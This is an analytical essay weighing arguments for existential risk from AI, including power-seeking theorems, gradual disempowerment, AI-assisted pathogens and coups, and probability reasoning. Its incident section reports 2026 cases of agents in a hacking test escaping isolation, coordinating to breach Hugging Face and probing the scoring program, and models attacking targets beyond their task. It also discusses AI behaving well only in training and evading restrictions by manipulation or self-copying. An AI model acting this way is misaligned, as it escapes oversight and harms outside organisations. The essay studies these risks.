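| Cohen and colleagues | A long-term planner that learns from reward | It pursues the signal instead of what the signal stands for. | At least 39% if AGI arrives by 2070 (Cohen's own essay) |
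| Yudkowsky and Soares | Superintelligence built with anything like current methods | Training produces preferences that nobody chose. | Close to certain if anyone builds it |

All four versions require an AI that is strong enough to win a contest with people, has aims that people did not intend, and has something to gain from the contest. They differ most over how likely training is to go badly wrong and how well people would respond. The risk also depends on the kind of AI. Carlsmith's numbers imply a risk of only about 10% even if people can build APS systems and have strong reasons to. But many of these systems would be far weaker than the superintelligence in the book, so he could consistently give a much higher number for an AI that strong.

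### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that power is useful to agents with almost any goal. Thorstad thinks their results fall short of what the argument for AI risk needs, because it is easy to confuse three claims:

- **Goal realisation:** certain things, such as resources, would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
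- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad accepts goal realisation but thinks nobody has shown that AI systems will be indifferent enough to everything else for the last claim to follow. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Hardly anyone wants to rule the world, and most people wouldn't want to even if they expected to succeed.

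The best-known theorems come from a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. In their model, an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state s is how well an agent could expect to do from there onwards, averaged over the rewards it might turn out to have:

power of s = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average of (V − R).

Here V is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R is the reward for being in s, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the weight given to later rewards. The theorems show that if one state offers a copy of every future another state offers, and perhaps more, the first state has at least as much power as the second for most ways of assigning the rewards. In many situations, moving towards the larger set of options also tends to be the best choice.

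A small example shows where "most" comes from. Suppose an agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in room A or room B. Rewards of 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to shutdown, A and B in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in only two of them, so staying on is better in the other four. With nine rooms instead of two, staying on is better in nine cases out of ten.

Thorstad's simplest objection is that an agent can avoid shutdown without taking over. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would go on to gather resources at the expense of others, but they don't prove it. An agent that wants to keep its options open might prefer to have people around, since a world without them offers fewer options.

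He also suggests replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can enter but never leave, each as harmless as counting sheep. If there are nine rooms and Dreamland has eighteen states, the best reward is in Dreamland two-thirds of the time. By this reasoning, we could make AI safe just by telling it about Dreamland. If that conclusion sounds absurd because a clever agent would see that counting eighteen sheep is much the same as counting seventeen, then the number of states is not a good guide to what agents do. Alexander and Cowen faced the same problem with lists of outcomes, where the answer depended on how one divided them.

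The most important objection for real AI is that nobody picks an AI's goals at random. Thorstad would rather help an old lady across the road than rob her. If you swapped the values he puts on these two outcomes, he would prefer robbery, but his honesty isn't a matter of luck, because his upbringing was never likely to produce the swapped values. Training might also make harmful goals unlikely, however many of them are possible. This seems right, and it means that counting possible goals can't support the argument by itself. But the objection assumes that training works fairly well, so it won't persuade anyone who accepts that alignment is difficult.

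In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a more modest claim with fewer assumptions about the agent's situation. He considers an agent that faces a series of choices and chance events and always maximises its expected utility. To represent complete ignorance about the agent's goals, he draws its utilities at random without favouring any outcome over another.

One part of the reasoning doesn't require probabilities. Each option can be described by a list of everything the agent could still bring about after choosing it. If one list contains everything on another, its best item is at least as good as the other's, whatever the agent wants. But in many choices, neither list contains the other. For example, someone might have to choose between a fortune in a country she can never leave and a modest income with the freedom to travel. Which option gives her more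 power depends on what she wants to do.

Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may be of little use for prediction, because many options can't be ranked by power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim becomes more useful if an agent has a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power, since an agent that could bring about any outcome would have the most power whatever its goals. So instrumental convergence may be little help in predicting how an AI will choose between two ordinary ways to finish a report, and more help in predicting what an AI will do if it could realistically take control of everything. Tarsney doesn't defend the whole argument for AI risk, partly because it is unclear whether alignment will be hard.

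Thorstad is more optimistic about training than those who argue that AI systems will seek power. He accepts that simple systems learn the wrong things. One system, rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Another learned to collect keys when it was supposed to use them to open chests. But he expects such mistakes to become rarer and milder as systems learn from more varied data. He asked GPT-4o how it would cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

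This shows that the model understood what people want, but not that it would act that way, especially over a long task where nobody asks about each step. Dung makes the same distinction when he says that an AI could be excellent at writing ethics papers without any motive to behave ethically.

Thorstad also sets a higher standard than Carlsmith's argument requires. Catastrophic goal pursuit is a claim about a *wide range* of agents, but Carlsmith needs only *some* of the systems in use to seek power, and together they could disempower humanity even if none of them aimed at total control. Carlsmith must still explain why many smaller grabs for power would add up to a permanent loss instead of a series of crimes and accidents that people put right, and the theorems don't help explain this.

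### Gaps in the basic case

In the AI Impacts essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace questions the step from intelligence to power, and also argues that "goal-directed" can mean very different things. A useful assistant might choose sensible actions for each task without pushing the whole world towards some outcome, and economic pressure may lead people to build agents with only this weaker kind of goal-directedness. Carlsmith partly agrees, giving a 20% chance that collections of specialised tools will do most of the work. The usual reply is that people will want to hand over longer and longer tasks, and a system that can run a project for months needs something close to a lasting goal.

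Grace also doubts that a small error in an AI's values would be disastrous. Nobody can write down exactly what a human face looks like, but image generators learned to produce convincing faces from examples, and AI might learn human values equally well. People's values also differ somewhat without making them want to destroy everyone else. However, a program that draws a face only has to produce something typical, while an AI that tries to get the highest possible score looks for unusual cases, where a nearly correct measure is most likely to fail, as it did with the tomatoes. This reply depends on AI pushing its goals to extremes, which brings us back to the first gap.

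An AI's goals might also be short-term. A system that cares only about the next hour has little use for large-scale power. Cohen's argument is explicitly about agents that plan over the long term, and Cohen and colleagues discuss building short-sighted agents as one way to avoid the risk. But some power is useful even within an hour, so an AI with short-term goals might still seek power on a smaller scale.

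The hardest objection to dismiss compares AI with companies. A large company can do things that no individual can, pursues aims that nobody exactly shares, and gains from having more power. The basic argument seems to imply that companies should already have destroyed us. Carlsmith answers that companies depend on human workers, so human abilities limit them and human values guide them. That difference is real, but it would matter less while AI systems still needed people for electricity, chips and repairs. Companies also show that an agent with strange aims can achieve a lot by working, trading and obeying the law, which are attractive methods when fighting would bring heavy losses. An AI that could win easily would have less reason to use them, and an AI that got rich legally might still leave people with little influence.

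### What the incidents of 2026 add

In 2021, a reader could reasonably have rejected the argument's first premise. That is much harder now, because companies use AI agents that make plans, write software and find weaknesses in other people's computers. The agents' commercial value has also made the incentives premise close to common ground. The premises about alignment and power-seeking are still in dispute, but people can now argue about them partly from evidence. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which restates Carlsmith's premises as claims to check against evidence, adds the condition that some AI systems know they are AI and can tell whether they are in training or in use. A system that could tell the difference might behave well only during training.

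In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and published its findings in August. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and less to steal the answers.

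Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include breaking out of a contained environment, hacking, and coordinating with other AI systems without permission. The agents did all of these, so such behaviour is no longer confined to thought experiments. But their apparent motive concerned one test. What they did was seriously wrong, but it doesn't show that they wanted power beyond that test. It would be much more worrying if agents kept their access after a test ended, used it for unrelated purposes, and tried to remove the people responsible for security.

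Still, the agents' focus on a task doesn't refute the argument, because instrumental convergence predicts that AI systems will seek power to accomplish their tasks. The July agents behaved roughly this way. For this to lead to disempowerment, AI systems would also need goals that last beyond a single task, and they would have to keep what they gained while people tried to take it back. METR's finding is little evidence that they would meet either condition.

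It comes closest to the argument of Cohen and colleagues, in which an AI tries to learn where its rewards come from. The two are very similar, but understanding a score is only the first step in their argument. The scoring program was also part of a test, so it may not have been what shaped the agents during training.

Other cases from the same year are mixed. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests, though people were partly at fault because the company had set up the tests incorrectly. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported on simulated tests of an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its filters against hacking turned off. The model attacked targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the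 comparison does not fit well with Thorstad's expectation that such failures will become less common as systems become more capable.

Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. This supports both sides of the dispute over alignment difficulty. A leading developer was struggling to keep a powerful model within its limits, but it noticed the problem and withheld the model from the public. One of Carlsmith's main reasons for doubt was that developers might do this. A model that hid its behaviour during tests would have been harder to catch.

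None of these cases shows a lasting drive for power, but they should still change some people's estimates. Suppose a reader now treats the first two premises as certain and, because of the incidents, raises her estimate for alignment difficulty from 40% to 60%. With Carlsmith's other numbers, her total is 14.8%. If the companies' reactions also persuade her that people would usually regain control, she might halve the 40% for disempowerment, which would lower her total to 7.4%. The incidents are much stronger evidence about whether AI systems will break rules than about whether people could stop them once they were strong enough to resist.

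## Which catastrophes do not require an AI with goals of its own?

A reader who is sure AI systems will never want power can reject the power-seeking argument and still have reasons to worry. Only two of the arguments in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) depend heavily on what an AI would want.

| Argument | What would go wrong | Does the AI need goals of its own? |
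|---|---|---|
| Competent non-aligned agents | AI agents with the wrong goals gain enough power to achieve them. | Yes |
| Second species | AI outdoes people at thinking and coordinating, and dominates them as they dominate other animals. | Probably |
| Loss of control via inferiority | AI makes better decisions than people, so they hand most decisions over to it. | No |
| Loss of control via speed | Events move too fast for people to make real choices. | No |
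| Human non-alignment | AI helps some people bring about a future that most others would consider catastrophic. | No |
| Catastrophic tools | AI speeds up the invention of other dangerous technologies and gives more people access to them. | No |
| Powerful black boxes | Powerful systems that nobody understands have unintended effects on a huge scale. | Not necessarily |
| Multi-agent dynamics | Competition, which AI makes fiercer, leads everyone to an outcome nobody wants. | No |
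| Large impacts | AI changes so much that some of the changes could be disastrous. | No |
| Expert opinion | Experts and forecasters often give extinction or a similar disaster a chance of 0.4% to 5%. | Depends on the expert's reasons |

AI Impacts notes that some of these ten arguments describe the same disaster in different terms, so a reader who gave each a 2% chance could not add them up to get 20%. Flint meant his argument about human power to cover all such routes at once, but testing a particular route requires examining its own premises.

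*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, an AI researcher's reply to the whole list of arguments, objects that several of them would apply to any technology. AI will amplify whatever people do, but so did electricity, and people don't generally call that an existential risk. Anyone who makes such an argument therefore has to explain how AI is different. For gradual disempowerment, engineered pathogens and seizures of power, the explanation is much the same. Large-scale efforts, such as running a country or carrying out a massacre, have usually required help from people who could refuse, but AI might do that work instead.

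### An economy that doesn't need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) illustrates the economic part of its argument with a cup of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas supply it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because somebody values their work. If AI did that work better and more cheaply, the money would go elsewhere, and there would be less reason to grow coffee.

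Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve citizens for similar reasons. A state needs people to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and mostly obey the law of their own accord. This gave states strong reasons to provide schools and extend the vote. The whole argument asks a reader to accept roughly the following:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
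2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thinking.
3. AI will reduce that need, and people will lose influence as a result.
4. AI will also make companies and states better at pursuing their existing incentives, including those that harm people.
5. Trouble in one system will spread to the others.
6. The losses will grow until people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, and nobody will be able to reverse this.

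Most readers probably accept the first premise. They probably accept the fifth too, since the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence governments and public attitudes. The second is less familiar because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. The third and sixth are the hardest to accept.

One objection to the third is that about 60% of US economic output has gone to pay for labour for over a century, through many waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks like weaving and arithmetic, so workers could move to other tasks, but AI could compete for those too.

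In this account, no AI has to want power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a similar loss of control through many small decisions that each seem sensible because they save time or money. A commenter on the AI researcher's reply gave the example of a company board that makes its chief executive consult an AI. Whenever the executive overrules the AI and turns out to be wrong, the shareholders trust the AI a little more.

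Several things would make institutions depend less on people. A company that insists on human oversight may lose business to one that lets a faster AI decide. Training a person takes years, while a developer can copy an AI and pay only for the computers to run it. People may also stop learning a skill once they expect AI to take it over, which leaves employers with fewer workers to choose from.

A general strike also threatens a government less when less of its tax revenue comes from people's work and spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% comes from these sources, so a strike would threaten 80% of the revenue. If the profits of AI companies later supplied 90%, the same strike would threaten only 10%.

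States that live on oil money give some idea of what could follow, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as governments that need less from their taxpayers and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway has a lot of oil and is still a democracy, perhaps because it already was one when it found the oil. Other democracies would also start with courts, elections and a free press, which might survive even if the state no longer needed its citizens' taxes. However, every oil state still needs people to guard the wells and run the ministries, and a fully automated state would not.

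### Who would own the machines?

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic accepts that people would no longer earn wages but doubts that they would all lose economic power. If AI systems did all the work and owned nothing, all the income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. If the systems earned wages, competition between copies could push those wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax them at more than 50%. The critic expects a small number of people to become extremely powerful, rather than everybody to lose power.

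A commenter answered in *Also very rough response* that this amounts to hoping that everyone owns index funds (which hold small stakes in many companies) or that the state taxes AI. The commenter added that indexing the economy is difficult. For instance, the most valuable new companies might not sell shares to the public. Kulveit and colleagues mention England's landed aristocrats, who entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. They also argue that paying people out of taxes on AI would make them dependent on a government that no longer needed them.

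Perhaps the economy would grow so much that people became very cheap to keep. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that people need land, food and energy, and that an AI could outbid them for these. In the paper's model, institutions protect people only while

AI's dependence on people + cost to AI of a conflict > share that people need,

unless the laws still bind after people have lost their leverage. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an AI-run economy would lose 20% of its output without people and another 10% in a conflict with them. People could then hold on to a share of up to 30%. If the two costs fell to 1% and 2%, the limit would be 3%.

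However, 3% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would be three times everything people now produce. Whether people could live well on it would depend on how much the price of land and energy had risen. The model also describes an AI that wants resources and bargains for them, so it assumes an AI with goals of its own, which the argument was supposed to avoid. Kulveit and colleagues can avoid this assumption by having companies and governments outbid people instead.

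The objection about ownership works well against the claim that *all* humans would lose power, but people who own no shares have much less reason to be reassured by it.

### Would people let it happen?

The critic also thinks that the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies could protect themselves. If their AI systems were truthful, they could warn these people that they were about to lose control and help them agree on how to prevent it. The critic guesses that everyone losing power even though alignment has been solved is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

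*Also very rough response* argues that whether aligned AI could lead to gradual disempowerment depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that AI does roughly what its developer wants and approves of, gradual disempowerment could still happen. For example, rival states could each have a loyal AI adviser and still be unable to end an arms race, because each adviser would serve only its own state. If "aligned" means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, the argument for gradual disempowerment fails, but such an AI would be much harder to build.

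The critic tried to build the most convincing version of the argument and found it better than expected. In it, about 20 companies develop leading AI systems, and the systems that flatter their users and play down distant risks sell best. People who prefer honest AI keep some control for a while, but they are a shrinking minority. The critic doubts that AI would remain only slightly misaligned for long, because millions of AI systems would spend years working on alignment. They would probably improve it unless they were sabotaging the work, in which case the danger would come from AI seeking power after all.

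A slow change also gives people time to react. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. People's expectations can change what happens, as when customers who think a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Similarly, people who expect AI to take away their influence might organise against it long before it does. But Jedlička also thinks that some of the most serious disruption could come from people's reactions to the prospect of advanced AI, as well as from AI itself.

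Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to be difficult because companies that profit from AI will use their wealth to influence governments and public opinion. People would also have to resist while AI could replace only some of them, because a strike works only while employers need the strikers. At that point, the harm might not look serious enough to make people act.

The critic's last objection is that handing decisions to AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Patients let surgeons make decisions for similar reasons, but they can switch surgeons. Handing decisions to AI would be much less risky if people could take them back.

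### Engineered pathogens

AI could also help someone make a disease that kills a large part of humanity. This is one case of the argument from catastrophic tools, and it needs these premises:

1. Some people would release a deadly engineered pathogen if they could.
2. Most of them can't, because they lack the skill.
3. AI will give many of them enough skill.
4. Nobody will stop them in time or contain the outbreak.
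5. The outbreak could kill nearly everyone, or do so much damage that humanity never recovers.

Few readers would deny the first premise, and the second is at least plausible. If both are true, a change in access could matter a great deal. Suppose that one person in a million would attack if able. If 10,000 people are able, the expected number of attackers is 0.01. If AI raised the number of able people to 10 million, the expected number would be 10, even though no one had become more malicious. These numbers are invented, and trained biologists may be more or less likely than other people to attack.

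Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the third premise in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots.) They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks in a laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the models' usual safety filters. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

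With only nine successes, this is weak evidence that AI makes no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have made success much less likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They later calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

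Other results suggest that AI helped a little. A larger share of people with AI than without it reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In an unplanned analysis that combined the tasks, the estimated success rate on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI, though the range of plausible values included no effect. People in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model.

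We can't infer from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help. The models it used often made mistakes that led users to ask for the wrong materials. AI companies have since replaced those models, and Hong and colleagues say that newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Users may also get better at asking for help. The participants had four hours of training with AI, and 40% of those with access to it never uploaded a picture of their work. For these reasons, Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

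In other respects, the trial was easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, all of which a real attacker would have to arrange. The trial also provides no evidence about trained biologists, who are better able to notice when an AI is wrong.

AI companies assess their newer models themselves. Hong and colleagues cite 2026 publications by OpenAI and Anthropic when they warn that high scores on knowledge tests may overstate how much AI helps in a real laboratory. The companies' scores are for newer models, while the trial measured what people could do with older ones. A larger trial with current models would be much better evidence than either.

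The argument could fail even if AI turns out to help a lot. The AI researcher thought it was really an argument against technological progress, since people who can't cope with a weapon invented with AI couldn't cope with the same weapon invented without it. But they might cope if it arrived decades later and few people could make it, because they would have time to develop vaccines and ways to detect outbreaks. AI Impacts raises the possibility that weapons capable of causing extinction may not be feasible soon, even with fairly advanced AI. Adamczewski's view that misuse is rarely existential in scale also counts against the fifth premise, but not everyone agrees with him. Ord, for example, puts the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30.

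### Seizing power without many helpers

A general planning a coup needs soldiers, and a dictator needs police officers, tax collectors and clerks. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. These people can refuse orders or stand aside while others overthrow the government.

The need for many people to cooperate in a coup might protect everyone else. If a coup needs 100 officers and each is independently 99% likely to obey, all of them will obey about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 500 officers, the chance is below 1%. Real coups can survive some refusals, and officers tend to watch what the others do, so the true chance of success may be much higher, but it still depends on how many people have to cooperate.

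AI could reduce that number by operating weapons, watching the population and doing the work of officials. It might also predict protests and help the authorities break them up before they grew. To conclude that this could be an existential catastrophe, a reader has to accept that

- some people would seize power if they could;
- until now they have needed many others to cooperate;
- AI will be able to replace most of those others, and will obey the people seizing power;
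- no rival company, state or branch of government will stop them; and
- they will be able to keep their power for good.

The first two are common knowledge. The third is contested because it requires AI that can do physical as well as office work. It also requires alignment to work well enough that the AI obeys the plotters. Someone who dismisses the power-seeking argument because alignment looks easy should therefore take this argument more seriously. If the AI only pretended to obey, the plotters might end up handing power to it.

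Soldiers that were copies of one AI would tend to behave alike, which could help or hinder a coup. If one copy would fire on a crowd, probably all of them would. But if the developers had successfully trained the AI to refuse illegal orders, every soldier would refuse the plotters' orders.

Power could also become concentrated without a coup. The critic of gradual disempowerment describes a slower process, in which a few owners and officials leave markets alone while everyone else's work loses its value. The critic worries more about coups, because a coup would concentrate power further and an attempt might not be obvious until it was too late to respond.

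The AI researcher who doubted most of the ten arguments fully accepted the one about human non-alignment, because almost any moral system becomes totalitarian if someone takes it to extremes. The researcher compared AI to nuclear weapons, which would probably be more dangerous if only one country had them, and tended to favour open-source AI for this reason. But if the argument about pathogens is right, giving everyone access to powerful AI is dangerous.

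AI Impacts suggests that people's values may be fairly similar, especially after long reflection, so a small group might not choose a future that others would hate, though few people would want to rely on that. The last premise is easier to doubt, because dictators die and their allies fall out. AI could protect a regime from uprisings and disloyal soldiers, but it is less clear that it could prevent quarrels among the people in charge. It is also debatable whether humanity has lost control of its future if a few humans still have it, although the distinction might not matter much to everyone else.

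### How much must a reader take on trust?

All three are mechanism arguments, but they require readers to take less on trust about how AI works internally than the power-seeking argument does. They depend more on claims about ambition, competition and malice, which readers can judge from experience.

The argument about pathogens comes closest to a shared-premise argument. Researchers can test its main disputed claim about AI in a laboratory, and a reader who accepts only the first three premises has good reason to fear a terrible outbreak. The argument for an existential catastrophe requires further premises that are much harder to support.

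The argument about seizing power is roughly in the middle. People know from history that some rulers will take as much power as they can, but they have never seen a government that could do without soldiers and officials. The argument also requires them to accept that such a government's rule could be permanent.

The argument for gradual disempowerment relies the least on widely shared premises. It depends on an unfamiliar explanation of why institutions serve people, on AI replacing most human work, and on people failing to correct the problem over many years. If the critic is right that everyone would lose power only if AI were misaligned, the argument also needs the premise that AI will be misaligned, which is one of the most disputed in the power-seeking argument.

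## Is an argument stronger or weaker for leaving out the mechanism?

The claim that AI will cause a catastrophe is at least as probable as the claim that AI will cause one by seeking power, because seeking power is only one way it could happen. People in experiments often judge the more specific claim in such pairs to be more probable, since a detailed story can seem likelier than a vague one that includes it. A writer who names no mechanism still needs a reason for the broader claim, and can rely on a premise without stating it, so they may have more to prove than it appears.

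### Premises set a minimum

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog thinks that Yudkowsky's parables and philosophical asides obscure a fairly simple argument. The version in *The Basic Case For Doom* has four steps:

1. People are going to build superintelligent AI.
2. It will be like an agent, with long-term goals that it tries to achieve.
3. People won't be able to align it.
4. An unaligned, agent-like AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad.

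A reader who gives each of the four steps a 50% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, gets 1/16, or about 6%. The blogger's figures are 50% for superintelligence within a decade, then 60%, 30% and 70% for the later steps, which also multiply to about 6%.

If an argument is valid, its conclusion is at least as probable as all its premises being true together. The four steps' joint probability of 1/16 is therefore a minimum for the risk. The probability could be higher, because people might align AI successfully and then use it to kill one another. Biola University's *Deductive Arguments and Probability* corrects the mistake of treating the premises' joint probability as the probability of the conclusion. A sceptic who gives the four steps a joint probability of one in a million has shown only that the risk is at least one in a million.

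The multiplication works because each 50% assumes the earlier steps are true. It can go badly wrong if the reader judges each step separately. Suppose four trains each run on half of all days. If they break down independently, all four run on one day in sixteen. If they stop only when every driver is on strike, all four run on half of all days. If two of them take turns using the same engine, all four never run on the same day. So four steps that each look 50% likely individually could have any joint probability from 0 to 50%.

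The probabilities of a valid argument's premises set a minimum probability for its conclusion, however the premises are related. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), the chance that the conclusion is false can't exceed the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If four premises are each 90% likely, the conclusion is at least 60% likely, and adding a fifth premise at 90% lowers that minimum to 50%. If four premises are each 50% likely, the minimum is zero.

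A premise counts against an argument only if the conclusion needs it, so a longer argument isn't always weaker, though these figures seem to favour short ones. If an argument for AI risk works with or without a fast takeoff, doubts about fast takeoff don't weaken it, even if the writer discusses the subject for ten pages.

### Adding a second route

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls a model of disaster conjunctive if several conditions must all hold for disaster to occur, and disjunctive if any one of them is enough. Adding a condition to a conjunctive model can only lower the probability of disaster, while adding one to a disjunctive model can only raise it.

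Suppose the reader who got 1/16 also sees a 10% chance that someone will use AI to make a pathogen that kills nearly everyone. If the two disasters are independent, the chance of escaping both is 15/16 × 9/10, or about 84%, so her total risk rises from about 6% to about 16%. If they could never both happen, the total would be the sum of the two risks, 16.25%. If AI would turn on people only when someone also released the pathogen, the total would be 10%. Correlation between the two disasters matters, but much less than correlation between the four steps.

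Routes often have steps in common. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives the formula

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Both paths require transformative AI to arrive (p₁) and take control (p₂). The AI is then either misaligned (p₃), or aligned but unwilling to accept correction (p₄). If each probability is 50%, the total is 1/8 + 1/16 = 3/16. But a reader who thinks transformative AI has only a 5% chance of arriving gets less than 2%, with the other probabilities unchanged. Adding more routes through transformative AI could not raise her total above 5%.

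An argument can also require all of certain premises but only one of several others. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) examines an argument that requires three premises to be true and also requires a powerful AI to get round whatever restrictions people place on it. The AI could do so by manipulating people, by copying itself or building tools, by tampering with the restrictions, or by a method nobody foresaw. If each of these four methods has an independent 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 15/16, whereas the chance that all four work is 1/16.

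To avoid counting the same disaster twice, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides existential outcomes into those that include a specified civilisation-scale catastrophe and those that don't, such as a possible gradual disempowerment. No outcome belongs to both groups, so the total probability is the sum of the two, even if the same causes contribute to both. Anyone who leaves out the second group in effect gives it a probability of zero.

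*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts extinction scenarios by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI. These five cases cover every possibility, so humanity survives only if people prevent all of them. However, a complete list is not evidence that anything on it is likely. A writer who names no route to extinction can include routes nobody has thought of, but still has to give some reason to think that the combined probability of all routes is large.

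### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a combined chance of 1/64. When Yudkowsky discussed this forecast in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Trump had passed four of the stages and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of winning the nomination. Silver's figures for the last two stages implied 25%.

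Yudkowsky uses the name for splitting an event into stages, multiplying their probabilities and ending up with a tiny number. He thinks people who do this tend to make three mistakes:

- They don't revise their estimates enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding. A Trump who had won four stages was a much stronger candidate than the one Silver had in mind.
- They treat stages as necessary when there are ways round them.
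- They avoid high probabilities, so every extra stage lowers the result. Ten stages at 80% give 11%, and twenty give about 1%.

One surprise doesn't prove that 2% was a bad estimate, and Yudkowsky concedes that a low figure might have been reasonable at the start. He also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that future doctors will be able to revive people frozen after death. One commenter pointed out that if the early stages went well, the most likely reason would be that the practice had become big and successful, which would make most of the later failures less likely. Kaufman would have had to adjust about thirty separate probabilities in this way.

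Other commenters disliked the word "fallacy", because breaking an event into stages is a normal way to estimate its probability. One had taken part in the Good Judgement Project, a forecasting tournament, and recalled that the best forecasters did this all the time. Their objection seems right. The mistakes Yudkowsky lists are real, but a critic has to show that a particular estimate contains them.

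Bentham's Bulldog later provided a good test case. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blogger put the risk of extinction from misalignment at 2.6%, which is the product of

- 90% that people build superintelligent agents at some point;
- 30% that ordinary training fails to align them;
- 30% that better methods fail too;
- 40% that people don't shut the AI down after some near misses; and
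- 80% that the AI is able to defeat humanity.

*The Basic Case* used a single 30% for the whole problem of alignment. The blogger divided this into two stages of 30% each, which reduced it to 9%. Keeping the single 30% would have given a result of 8.6%. The lower number could still be correct, but if ordinary training fails because alignment is very hard, better methods are also less likely to work.

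Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, accused the review of the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger had anticipated this objection and answered that each probability already assumed the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms accepts that reasoning in stages is sometimes good, but he shows that it can also make survival look unlikely. If humanity has a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years, given that it survived the years before, its chance of lasting the century is only 37%. Whichever outcome a person splits into stages will therefore tend to look unlikely.

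Harms also lists disasters that the five stages leave out, including gradual disempowerment and dangers nobody has identified. The review put the risk from misuse at 8%, about three times its 2.6% for misalignment. The 2.6% covers only one route to disaster, so quoting it as the total risk from AI would be a mistake.

### A short argument can contain many assumptions

Carlsmith was aware that splitting his argument into six premises might lower his probability estimate, but he also warns that using very few premises can hide how many things have to be true at once.

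The last step of *The Basic Case* is a good example. The sentence "an unaligned, agent-like AI will kill everyone or do something similarly bad" contains at least these claims:

- The AI's goals differ from people's by enough to matter.
- Pursuing those goals conflicts with human survival.
- The AI would sooner remove people than trade with them or work around them.
- It is strong enough to succeed.
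- Nobody stops it, including other AI systems.

The blogger gives the whole step a probability of 70%. To agree, a reader needs to give each of the five claims about 93%, assuming the earlier ones are true. That may be reasonable, but she might not notice how much she is granting when one sentence combines all five. The claim about how far the goals differ is controversial by itself. One commenter objected that people who worry about AI treat alignment as either perfect or absent, while engineers make cars safer a little at a time.

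Vague words can hide assumptions too. Another commenter asked whether "superintelligent" means 10% smarter than a human or a hundred times smarter. The weaker meaning makes it easier to believe that people will build it, while the stronger one makes it easier to believe that it would defeat us. If a reader accepts the first claim under the weaker meaning and the second under the stronger one, the claims are about different systems and don't form a single argument.

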